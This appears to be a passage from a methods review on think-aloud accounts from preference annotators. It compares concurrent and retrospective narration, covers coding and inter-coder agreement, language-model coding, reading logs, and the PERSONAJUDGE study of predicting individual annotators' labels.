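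All the participants knew before they started that they would have to narrate. The experiment therefore shows that the timing of narration affects how people work, but not how either arrangement compares with ordinary use of a website. Russo and colleagues included a group that worked silently and gave no account afterwards, and found that expecting to give a retrospective account changed accuracy on some of their puzzles. Hertzum reports a study in which participants rated their workload as heavier when they spoke afterwards than when they spoke during the task.

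In a labelling study, an annotator who expects an interview might reread a response to have something to say about it, or pick the response that is easier to defend. The interaction log would record the extra time spent rereading, but not the reason for the choice.

### What the usability studies add up to

Hertzum's review contains 42 comparisons of concurrent and retrospective think-aloud from its 29 studies. Most participants were adults using websites or other fairly simple software in a laboratory. The review combines the comparisons, giving more weight to those with more precise results.

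For success and detection rates, the effect is the logarithm of the retrospective rate divided by the concurrent rate, so 0 means the two rates are equal. An effect of 0.04 means the retrospective rate is about 1.04 times the concurrent one. If people who think aloud while working complete 60% of their tasks, people who work in silence would complete about 62%.

For the other measures in the table below, the effect is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants vary. If working times have a standard deviation of five minutes, an effect of −0.43 means people who work in silence finish about two minutes sooner on average. A minus sign always means the concurrent figure was higher.

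Each effect also has a 95% interval, the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well. When the interval includes zero, the two methods may not differ on average.

| Outcome | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Comparisons | Conclusion in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 16 | No difference |
| Time spent on the tasks | −0.43 | −0.64 to −0.21 | 9 | Longer when thinking aloud |
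| Total time, including narration | 2.09 | −0.48 to 4.67 | 6 | Probably longer for retrospective |
| Problems found per session | −0.07 | −0.52 to 0.37 | 14 | No difference |
| Share of all known problems found | −0.14 | −0.38 to 0.09 | 16 | No difference |
| Share of remarks that describe actions | −2.29 | −6.58 to 2.00 | 3 | Probably higher for concurrent |
| Share that explain actions or state problems | 1.27 | −1.31 to 3.85 | 4 | Probably higher for retrospective |
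| Share that recommend design changes | 2.78 | −5.18 to 10.75 | 4 | Probably higher for retrospective |

Time spent on the tasks is the only outcome in the table whose interval excludes zero. The conclusions marked "probably" depend on Hertzum's rule for small groups of studies, which treats an effect of 0.8 or more as likely to matter even if it is not statistically significant. The rule is sensible because a few small studies can easily miss a real difference, but it also means that the findings about what people say, which matter most for labelling, are among the least certain in the review.

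The figure for design recommendations is especially unreliable. In one experiment with 12 people, recommendations made up 0.4% of what participants said while working and 5.8% of what they said afterwards. Participants barely differed from one another, so dividing this difference of about five percentage points by the standard deviation gave an effect size of 10.5. Another of the four comparisons found significantly more recommendations when people spoke during the task.

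The estimate of extra session time is easier to believe, despite its wide interval. People who narrate over a video have to watch their session again, and in a test of a healthcare system this raised the average session time from 50 minutes to 87. The interval is wide partly because some researchers avoided the video. When Ji and Rau tested a chatbot, participants looked back over their chat history instead, and the whole session took about 19 minutes with either method. An annotator could look back over a prompt and two responses in much the same way, although this brings back less of the session than a replay does.

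"No difference" also needs to be interpreted with some care, because the interval for the share of known problems found, converted from logarithms, runs from about 32% lower for the retrospective method to about 9% higher. An average close to zero can also hide real differences between settings. Five of the 16 comparisons significantly favoured the concurrent method, and three favoured the retrospective one.

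Two tests of university library websites got different results on whether thinking aloud reduces the number of tasks people complete. Van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2003), in *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols*, gave 40 students seven searches to do in an online catalogue. Those who thought aloud completed 2.6 searches on average, and those who worked in silence completed 3.3. Van den Haak and colleagues put this down to the double workload of searching and talking. Alhadreti and Mayhew (2018), in *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*, gave 60 students seven tasks on another library's site and found no significant difference, with averages of 4.9 for those who thought aloud and 4.5 for those who worked in silence.

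Students found the earlier tasks much harder, which may explain the difference. Talking probably does little harm when people have attention to spare, but it may do more when they are already struggling. If so, thinking aloud would have little effect on an easy preference comparison and more on a comparison of two long answers about tax law. This is a guess based on only two studies.

The studies also disagree about what talking contributes. In the 2003 test, van den Haak and colleagues found about 14 problems per person with each method. They found 4.5 of these through speech alone in the retrospective sessions, compared with 0.5 in the concurrent ones. People who spoke during the task mostly talked about difficulties that the researchers could already see on the screen. Alhadreti and Mayhew found more problems with the concurrent method, 9.6 per person compared with 6.4, and more of them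 through speech alone, but many of the extra problems were minor.

The similar success rates in Hertzum's review could mean that neither method affects how people work, or that both affect it to a similar degree. People in the retrospective groups worked in silence, but some of them knew that they would have to narrate afterwards, which may have changed how they worked.

### Accounts of a decision

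*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (Kuusela and Paul, 2000) examined people making a decision, which is more like what annotators do than using a product to complete a task, as people do in the usability studies. The concurrent accounts contained more segments, the short units into which researchers divide speech before coding it, and revealed more about the steps between first seeing the options and making the final choice. The retrospective accounts contained more statements about the final choice.

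These results are less favourable to retrospective accounts than the usability tests are, perhaps because researchers studying decisions depend more on what participants say. A usability tester can see someone click the wrong link, so it may matter little if that person later forgets what they were thinking. Making a decision involves much less visible behaviour. If an annotator leaned towards A for half a minute and then changed their mind because of one sentence in B, the researcher may only learn of it if the annotator mentions it.

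van den Haak and colleagues point out that Kuusela and Paul gave participants nothing to help them recall what they had done. The missing steps therefore show what people leave out without help, and a replay might bring some of them back. van den Haak and colleagues also describe an experiment from 1983 in which Hoc and Leplat asked people to put letters in order on a computer using a limited set of commands. Participants first gave an account without help and then talked through a replay of every step, taken from a computer log. The unaided accounts had gaps and distortions, but the accounts given over the replay were similar to concurrent ones. The task was a puzzle, but a labelling study could build much the same kind of replay from its interaction log.

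The type of replay may also affect how much people say. Hertzum's review includes nine comparisons of how many remarks people made, with results ranging from five times as many with the concurrent method to four times as many with the retrospective one. Retrospective accounts contained more remarks in all four comparisons that replayed a video overlaid with the participant's eye movements, and in none of the other five. Those four comparisons come from only two small studies, so something else about the studies could explain the difference.

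### What retrospective accounts did better

Retrospective accounts tend to contain a larger share of explanations than accounts given during the task, but not always a larger number. In an experiment by McDonald and colleagues, explanations and statements of problems made up 14% of what ten people said while working and 44% of what they said afterwards. They averaged 156 remarks while working and 31 afterwards, so the average person gave more than 20 explanations or problems during the task and about 14 afterwards. The same people gave both accounts, so they may have seen no need to repeat themselves in the second.

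Other experiments are more favourable to retrospective think-aloud. In the 2003 library test, people could give talking their full attention once they had finished the searches, and they raised problems that no observer had noticed. Van den Haak and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to talk in a foreign language after a task than during it. This would help annotators who label text in their second language, but the 2003 experiment did not test the idea.

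Retrospective sessions can also take longer to analyse. Alhadreti and Mayhew needed about twice as long for testing and analysis with the retrospective method as with the concurrent one. They also had a third group speak both during the task and afterwards, which took about twice as long as speaking only during the task but revealed about as many problems. But in a mobile game test that Hertzum describes, the researchers analysed video-cued retrospective sessions in 24% less time than concurrent ones, because people spoke more audibly and the researchers had to replay the recordings less often.

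Some people also find it stressful to watch a replay of their own mistakes. In a study of frail, elderly people using an email program, the researchers stopped three of five retrospective sessions for this reason. Most annotators would probably mind less, but some might react similarly if they suspect that the replay is a check on their work.

### From interface problems to the basis of a judgement

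Usability testers count problems with an interface. If a participant says during the replay that the search button is hard to find, the tester can confirm it by looking at the page. It hardly matters whether the participant noticed the problem during the task or only in the video, because the designer can move the button either way.

Researchers running a labelling study want to learn the basis of a judgement, and a thought that first occurred to the annotator during the replay can't have been part of it. Explanations and new observations, which are a strength of the retrospective method in usability testing, therefore need the most checking in a labelling study. The running descriptions that annotators give while working are also less useful than they may seem, because an interaction log already records, for example, when an annotator returned to Response A.

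Thinking aloud is likely to lengthen annotation sessions whether it happens during the task or afterwards, because talking slowed people down in most of these studies and watching a replay adds time to any session. The effect of talking on performance is much harder to predict. Someone testing a website can talk between clicks, but an annotator spends most of a comparison reading and would struggle to read one sentence while saying another. Annotators might stay silent until they have nearly decided, which would leave out the early steps that make a concurrent account valuable.

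In a preference comparison, the closest measure to task success is whether talking changes the choice. A researcher could test this by having annotators judge the same pairs twice, a few days apart, and asking a random half to think aloud the second time. The silent half is needed because people often change their answers anyway, as they did on about a third of the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If annotators who thought aloud changed 30% of their choices, that alone would not be evidence of reactivity. To measure the effect of expecting an interview, the researcher could add a third group that judges silently the second time but knows it will have to narrate afterwards.

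## Coding the accounts and checking them against other records

To compare think-aloud transcripts from many annotators, researchers code them by splitting the speech into segments and giving each segment a code from an agreed list. The codes record only what annotators said, so researchers need other evidence to check whether the annotators remembered correctly, such as a record of what they read or the labels they give to later items.

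### Splitting and coding the ibuprofen account

A researcher can cut a transcript at each new idea or wherever the log records an action. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), students talked while using a tutoring program, and the researchers merged everything a student said between two logged actions, such as an attempt or a request for a hint, into one segment. This makes speech easy to match to the log, but a segment may mix different kinds of statement. In the ibuprofen account, everything about the time between the pointer reaching Response B and the scroll back to A would become one segment. It would contain both a description of B's kidney warning and a memory of wondering whether A had mentioned it, which cutting at each clause would separate.

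The researcher also needs a list of codes. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, compared 101 annotation papers with the methods of qualitative research. Annotation projects typically fix the labels in advance and pay other people to apply them. Qualitative researchers usually develop codes from the text, apply the codes themselves and revise them until new text produces no new codes. A think-aloud researcher can combine the two approaches by drafting codes from a few transcripts, revising them until they stop changing, and then applying the final list to every transcript, including those first few.

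For the ibuprofen account, the draft list might separate remembered thoughts, explanations that occurred to the annotator later, and descriptions of the replay.

| Segment | Code | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|
| "I read A and thought, okay, fine, nice and short" | Remembered thought | Reports a reaction during the task |
| "Then B said it can be bad for your kidneys with that drug" | Description of the replay | The warning is on the screen |
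| "and I wondered if A had said that too" | Remembered thought | The screen doesn't show what the annotator wondered |
| "so I went back to the end" | Description of the replay | The replay shows the scroll |
| "It just said a few days is fine for most people" | Description of the replay | The annotator could be reading the line from the screen |
| "Then, I don't know what I was thinking" | No code fits | The annotator reports having no memory |
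| "And I picked B" | Description of the replay | The replay shows the click |
| "B's easier to read as well, looking at it now" | Later explanation | "Looking at it now" places the thought in the interview |

The list needs a fourth code for "no memory", because it is worth counting how often annotators can't recall what they were thinking when they chose a label. Only two of the eight segments are remembered thoughts, and four describe things anyone could see in the replay.

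Some of these codes are debatable. The annotator may well remember noticing the kidney warning, but a coder can't distinguish that memory from something the annotator just read on the screen. The table therefore uses "description" for any segment the annotator could have got from the replay. This cautious rule will misclassify some real memories. Even with the rule, "remembered thought" only means that the annotator presented the thought as a memory.

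A separate set of codes could record each segment's topic, such as safety or length, and which response the segment favours. In this account, the only remembered opinion about quality is that A was "nice and short", which favours the response the annotator rejected. Counting topics alone would list length among the annotator's considerations without showing that the comment about it favoured the rejected response.

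### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same sample of transcripts without seeing each other's work. It also helps to hide the interaction log from them, because a coder who knows that the annotator scrolled back to A may be more likely to code a statement about A as a memory. The coders then compare their results, discuss the differences and clarify the rules. In the study of the tutoring program, two coders coded 162 utterances this way before dividing the rest between them.

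The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of segments on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments is a remembered thought. Each applies the code to 50 segments, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would apply the code to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of segments and both would withhold it from another 25%, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders' agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

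The same 80% agreement can be much less impressive for a rare code. Suppose each coder labels only 10 of the 100 segments as later explanations, and they agree on 80. They never gave this code to the same segment, and all 80 agreements are on segments where neither coder used it. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, compared a language model's scores for interview transcripts with scores agreed by two experts. On one theme, the scores matched for 93% of transcripts, but kappa was only 0.20. Kappa can also be too harsh when nearly every segment belongs in the same category, so researchers should report raw agreement and how often each code occurs alongside kappa.

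Longer lists of codes lower percent agreement. Two people who sorted research papers for *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) agreed on 65.9% of papers when they had 22 codes to choose from and on 86.4% when they had three. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680, because coders are far less likely to agree by chance with 22 codes.

Researchers conventionally call a kappa above about 0.6 "substantial", but an overall figure doesn't show which codes the coders confused. In a think-aloud study, confusing a remembered thought with a later explanation is a more serious error than confusing two topics, so it makes sense to report kappa for each code. The tutoring study did this, with values from 0.77 for enacting a plan to 1.00 for realising an error.

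Researchers should also calculate agreement before resolving differences. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to pushy users, agreement among three human coders was 0.46 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It rose to 0.79 after one person ruled on the disputed cases. According to the paper, the higher figure largely reflects how consistent that person's rulings were.

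### Why agreement doesn't make an account true

Suppose the ibuprofen annotator chose B for its layout but sincerely says they chose it for the kidney warning. Two coders will both correctly code the statement as being about safety. Their kappa could be 1.0 even though the stated reason is false, because they work from the transcript, which contains no independent evidence of what the annotator was thinking.

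Coders can agree on a poor reading of the transcript. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The human coders agreed fairly well on a code about English language skills, but in disputed cases the researcher endorsed that code 30% of the time when a person had applied it and 61% of the time when a model had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow an interpretation. However, only one researcher judged the code sets, and the numbers for individual codes are small, so another expert might have sided with the human coders.

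### Coding with language models

Manual coding is slow, which is one reason think-aloud studies tend to be small. Wurgaft and colleagues automated it for their recordings of people speaking while they played the Game of 24. Their process had four steps:

1. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the recording.
2. A language model removes transcripts that contain nothing relevant to the puzzle.
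3. Another language model, guided by ten worked examples, turns each transcript into computer code that maps the player's search. Each point on the map is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation or a subgoal.
4. A program checks the map for mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a number the player didn't have, and returns it to the model for correction up to five times.

Two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen recordings by hand and compared their maps with those of seven models. They measured how many changes it would take to turn one map into another, because kappa doesn't suit maps. Every model's maps differed more from the researchers' maps than the researchers' maps differed from each other, though the ranges overlapped a lot for the best models. The researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 recordings. At that rate, all 4,947 usable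 recordings would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that made the fewest errors, coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74.

Part of this success depends on the task. A program can check whether a player had an 8 available to multiply by 3, but it has no similar rule for deciding whether "nice and short" is a memory or a fresh impression. Even for arithmetic, the maps could not represent thoughts such as "There has to be some multiplication here". Accounts of preference comparisons contain many vague thoughts like this.

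Other studies have compared how models and people apply ordinary text codes. *Bridging Talk and Thought* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify what people said while solving problems together. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes. The table gives the kappas from these studies and from *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*.

| Study | Material | Between people | Between model and people |
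|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Talk and Thought* | Utterances in group problem-solving | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, 22 codes | Research papers | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, three codes | Research papers | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Tang and colleagues | Whole interview transcripts | Not given; two experts agreed on each score | 0.36 to 0.61 |

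In the interview study, the effect of asking the model to reason step by step depended on the coding instructions. The request raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with instructions that Tang and colleagues had refined on a separate set of transcripts, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the unrefined instructions.

None of these studies coded retrospective accounts. Liu and colleagues' models agreed with people most on codes with concrete wording, such as grading, and least on codes that depended on a teacher's unstated purpose. This suggests that a model should easily code "I went back to the end" as an action, but would have more difficulty separating memories from later explanations. That distinction may depend on a change of tense or a phrase such as "looking at it now", and some annotators give no such clue.

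A second model is not an independent second coder, because models share habits of interpretation. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of codes by dividing the number of codes in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.30 between models and people, while pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. A single model can also produce nearly the same codes each time and still disagree with people. However, disagreement with people didn't mean the models were worse, since a blinded expert preferred the human codes in only 51.5% of decided cases.

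A safer approach is for two people to code a random sample and compare the model's codes with both of theirs before the model codes the rest. Tang and colleagues also suggest running the model several times and giving a person the cases where its answers vary.

### PreferRead, a record of what annotators read

After coding the accounts, the researcher can compare specific statements with a record made during the task, as Guan and colleagues did with eye movements. For preference comparisons, the most detailed record comes from PreferRead, the blurred-text dataset that de Langis and colleagues built.

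PreferRead covers 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. The team recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, and each completed a tutorial and then ten comparisons in random order. Three annotators judged each pair, and the software randomised which response appeared on which side. The team had left out the longest examples, so a prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words.

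The software logged each time the mouse entered or left a piece of text. To estimate reading time, de Langis and colleagues added up the time spent on each word, ignoring stops shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds. They dropped the 1.9% of trials in which the annotator read less than a tenth of the words. They counted a section (the prompt or either response) as re-read if the annotator left it and came back for at least a second.

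Annotators re-read the prompt or a response in 54% of trials. The figure for responses alone may be lower, although the paper's summary describes the 54% as re-reading a response. Annotators re-read the response they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, the one they rejected in 25.4%, and the prompt in 26.1%. When they re-read anything, they usually returned to the chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. They went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of trials.

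They also skipped many words, more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose and especially towards the end, which suggests that many of them made up their minds partway through.

Agreement between annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.25. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses. Those who disagreed also moved between sections a little more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The share of words read did not differ detectably between the two groups.

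De Langis and colleagues interpret re-reading as careful review and going back and forth as indecision. This is plausible, but closely matched responses could cause both more switching and more disagreement, which may explain some of the pattern. The differences are also small. The interface may have affected reading too, since some pilot participants complained that uncovering text with the mouse slowed them down.

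A researcher could collect records like PreferRead's alongside a retrospective think-aloud and use them to check some of the annotators' statements. PreferRead itself contains no spoken accounts, so it doesn't show how accurately annotators describe their reading.

| Statement in an account | Record that would contradict it | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "I read both answers to the end" | The last lines of one response stayed blurred | Whether the annotator took in what they uncovered |
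| "I went back to check A" | The annotator never returned to A | What they were checking if they did return |
| "I hardly looked at B" | The annotator spent 20 seconds uncovering B line by line | How much attention they paid |
| "I spotted the wrong date" | The date stayed blurred | Whether they recognised the error at the time |
| "I chose B for its kidney warning" | The warning stayed blurred | Whether the warning affected the choice if they read it |
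| "A sounded smug" | All of A stayed blurred | Whether A gave them that impression at the time |

The researcher should use the unfiltered mouse data for the statements about blurred text. Someone might recognise a date in less than 160 milliseconds, and the filtered data would then wrongly suggest that they hadn't seen it.

A match is weaker evidence than a contradiction because some statements will match by chance. If annotators re-read something in 54% of comparisons, an annotator who says "I went back and checked" after every comparison will be right about half the time. A statement about returning to one particular line is less likely to match by chance. A match also counts for less if the annotator has already seen the replay. The ibuprofen annotator, for example, had just watched themselves go back to the end of A.

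### Predicting later labels

An annotator who says they care most about accuracy should tend to choose the more accurate response in new comparisons. A researcher can test this by listing the criteria from an annotator's accounts and using them to predict the annotator's labels for other items.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a related test on choices between homes to rent and between films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for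 homes.

Around half of the participants in the home studies seem to have used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. Morris and colleagues also showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, by contrast, outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as participants' own reports.

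Choosing a home from a list of attributes is simpler than comparing two AI responses, and the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Chen and colleagues studied real responses to prompts and found that specific comments predicted how much weight a person gave to length, while general priorities such as factuality did not. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation. An annotator's comment that "this one goes on too long" may therefore be a better basis for prediction than a statement that they value clarity.

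An accurate account can fail to predict a person's later choices because the person's criteria can change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved several trade-offs. Some also appeared to change how they weighed the patients' characteristics from one session to the next.

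*PERSONAJUDGE* found that adding annotators' retrospective accounts improved a model's predictions of their other labels. Such predictions should be compared with predictions based on a different annotator's criteria or on the labelling guidelines. If those are just as accurate, the account reveals little about this annotator. Even a criterion that predicts someone's labels very well may not have been on their mind when they made any one comparison.

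### Changing the response

The most direct test of a stated reason is to change the feature the annotator cites and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applied this test to language models. When a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate was that the profile lacked some fact, the researchers added the fact and repeated the question. In one example, adding the fact changed the model's choice, while other edits did not.

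In the ibuprofen comparison, a researcher could add B's kidney warning to Response A. If annotators who cited the warning now choose A more often, the warning probably contributed to their original choices. If they still choose B, the warning may not have been needed for their original choice, though it could have been enough by itself. Someone who liked B for both its warning and its layout would still choose it if one of those advantages disappeared.

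The same method can test features that annotators never mention. The researcher might keep the advice in both responses the same but change A's layout to make it as easy to read as B. If the label changes, layout influenced the choice. An account that didn't mention layout would then be incomplete, though everything in it could still be true.

It is hard to change one feature of a response without changing others. Adding a warning, for example, also makes the response longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to exaggerate one of five features, such as length, jargon or flattery. The model then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, and the study compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. The study collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. People preferred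 the flattering version about half the time, while language-model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The study didn't ask people for their reasons, but the same pairs could test whether annotators who say they ignore flattery do.

Annotators may also change a label by chance when they repeat a comparison. Suppose an annotator has cited a safety warning as a reason for their choice in 40 comparisons. The researcher adds an equivalent warning to the rejected response in 20 of them and repeats the other 20 unchanged. If the annotator changes their choice in nine of the altered pairs and six of the unaltered ones, the difference could easily be chance. Testing one person's reasons would take many more pairs, and they might remember the originals. Showing different versions to different annotators is easier, but it gives an average that may not apply to the person who gave the account.

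Changing a feature tests only whether it influenced the choice, and not whether the annotator remembered their thoughts correctly.

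## A worked case from 4,200 preference judgements

*PERSONAJUDGE*, by researchers from Amazon and two US universities, collected a label, an interaction log and a retrospective account for each of 4,200 preference comparisons. Developers often use language models to judge responses in place of people, but they usually aim for the majority view, which may not match any single annotator's. *PERSONAJUDGE* aimed to have a model imitate individual annotators, so it used their accounts to help predict their judgements.

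### Judging in silence, then narrating

The 32 annotators were in-house professionals who worked remotely on their own laptops. They judged conversations from Anthropic's public preference data, each three to five turns long. They chose the more helpful of two responses for 700 conversations and the more harmless one for another 700. Three annotators judged each conversation. Each set had 21 annotators, who judged 100 conversations apiece, and ten people worked on both sets.

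Annotators learned the procedure in a live video call or from a recorded tutorial, then did ten practice items. In the main task, the screen showed the conversation on the left, the two responses at the upper right, and three choices below them: prefer A, neutral or prefer B. The software logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, waits and text selections. It also revealed content in stages as the annotator progressed, so annotators who later described reading the conversation before the responses may have done so partly because of the page's design.

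Annotators then opened a second screen, where they could replay and review their own interactions. The three headings for their spoken account, which covered the conversation, the responses and the choice, appeared beside the replay. Annotators worked in batches of ten and could stop after any batch, because narrating took a lot of mental effort.

The researchers don't state how long annotators waited between judging an item and narrating it, or whether they narrated after each item or each batch, so it is unclear how easily they could have confused items. The practice items also taught annotators to expect the narration. By the final batch of a set, each had explained 90 earlier choices, which may have made them look for reasons while they judged.

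The table gives the time per item. The judging times leave out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds.

| Stage | Harmlessness, mean | Harmlessness, median | Helpfulness, mean | Helpfulness, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging in silence | 56.2 s | 48.0 s | 57.4 s | 47.0 s |
| Narrating over the replay | 308.5 s | 280.6 s | 275.3 s | 209.8 s |

At the mean rates, judging 100 harmlessness items takes about 1.6 hours and narrating them takes 8.6. Narration for the whole study took roughly 340 hours. Collecting the interaction logs took no extra time because the software recorded them while people judged.

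A five-minute account of a one-minute judgement probably contains more than recalled thoughts. Speech is slower than thought, and the recordings may include silences while the replay ran, but by Ericsson and Simon's estimate, an annotator could store only a handful of new thoughts in that minute. Much of the rest is probably description of the screen or explanation worked out afterwards.

### How the prediction test worked

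The researchers divided each annotator's 100 items into 40 that could serve as examples and 60 for testing. The test then had four steps:

1. The model receives one, two, four or eight of the annotator's past comparisons with their labels. Depending on the condition, each example also includes the account, the interaction log, both or neither.
2. The model reads a new comparison and predicts whether this annotator would have a preference at all.
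3. If it predicts a preference, it receives examples in which the annotator preferred one response, and predicts which response they would choose this time.
4. The researchers check whether the prediction matches the label the annotator gave.

They ran all 64 combinations of four language models, four example counts and four kinds of example, which produced 161,280 predictions. Random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time. The table averages over the models and, where examples were given, over the number of examples.

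| What the model received | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labels and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Labels, logs and accounts | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Labels and accounts | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Adding accounts to the labels raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. On 60 test items, that is about one more correct prediction for harmlessness and two for helpfulness. Only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

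Adding logs lowered accuracy, significantly on harmlessness. The model received the logs as long lists of events with coordinates and times, which may have been hard to connect with the annotator's opinions. The researchers suggest that summaries, such as how often someone re-read a response, might work better. The re-reading patterns that de Langis and colleagues found make this plausible. The researchers had both a log and an account for every comparison, but they do not report checking one against the other.

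### What the 9.9-point gain includes

The largest improvement came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that included accounts. The model predicted 58.1% of harmlessness labels correctly, 9.9 points more than it did with no examples. On helpfulness it reached 55.8%, a gain of 5.8 points. These gains combine the effects of the accounts and of seeing the annotator's labels, so they overstate what the accounts added.

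The researchers also recommend this combination based on the same results they use to test it. The best of 64 combinations will usually look better than it would in a new study. Tested alone, the recommended combination beat the same model with no examples at p = 0.046 on harmlessness and p = 0.008 on helpfulness. After correction for testing all 64 combinations, three gains remained significant on harmlessness and none on helpfulness.

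The models probably improved partly because the examples showed that "neutral" was a realistic answer. Annotators chose it for 43.9% of harmlessness items and 31.1% of helpfulness items. None of the four models predicted it more than 4% of the time without examples, but they predicted it 10% to 20% of the time once they had them. For one harmlessness annotator, the models were right 5% to 18% of the time without examples and 77.5% of the time with four examples. An annotator who answered "neutral" to most items would produce this pattern, and a model could predict those answers fairly well without understanding the annotator's reasons.

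To test whether the examples were useful because they came from the right person, the researchers compared predictions from an annotator's own examples with predictions from other annotators' examples. Predictions from the annotator's own examples were better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so those examples did contain some personal information. The researchers say this advantage grows with the number of examples. It did on harmlessness, rising from nothing with one example to about four points with eight, but on helpfulness it was already four points with one. The comparison replaced labels and accounts together, so it can't show how much of the personal information was in the accounts.

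Always guessing an annotator's most common label would do about as well as the language models with examples. The guess would be right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, while the models averaged 48.0% and 51.0%, and neither difference was significant. The models' averages include the weak combinations with logs. The recommended combination scored higher than the simple guess on both tasks, but the researchers don't report a significance test for that comparison, and a project would need one before paying for hundreds of hours of narration.

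The results are also modest for the items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged them. The models predicted the annotator's label correctly on 36.7% of these items for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Random guessing would get 33.3% right, so the models recovered only a little of what made these annotators different. The researchers point out that a method based on the majority label would get all of these items wrong by definition.

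### Why a useful account can be untrue

Suppose an annotator chooses Response A for its friendly tone but, while watching the replay, says they chose it because Response B refused the request without offering an alternative. They are wrong about this choice, but they do usually mark down such refusals. A model given this explanation will predict that they reject such refusals in other comparisons, and it will often be right.

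Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, improved a model's predictions of human ratings by using reasoning that no annotator had produced. The ratings covered stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. A language model generated reasoning and a rating for each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first attempt whose rating matched the human one. They trained a smaller model on this reasoning and the ratings. Its average agreement with human rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on ratings alone gave 0.191.

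They also tried deliberate rationalisations, giving a model an item and its human rating and asking it to explain how someone might have arrived at that rating. When the team used these explanations to rewrite the guidelines for judging whether chatbot responses were correct, other models' agreement with people rose from 0.354 to 0.376, compared with 0.370 for reasoning produced before the rating. The average squared error got worse with the after-the-fact explanations, so the two kinds weren't fully equivalent. Both experiments predicted ratings that summarised several people's views, whereas *PERSONAJUDGE* predicted individuals' ratings. Still, text can improve predictions of human ratings even when it doesn't record anyone's thoughts.

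Individual annotators explain themselves in recognisable ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations by four people who labelled the same pairs of sentences for natural language inference. A computer program identified the annotator from one label and its explanation 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. From the average of 50 labels and their explanations, it was right 96% of the time. Some of these patterns are writing habits, such as longer explanations or more frequent use of the first person, and others may reflect how people interpret the task. Both kinds could be stable even if the explanations do not correctly describe how the person reached a particular label.

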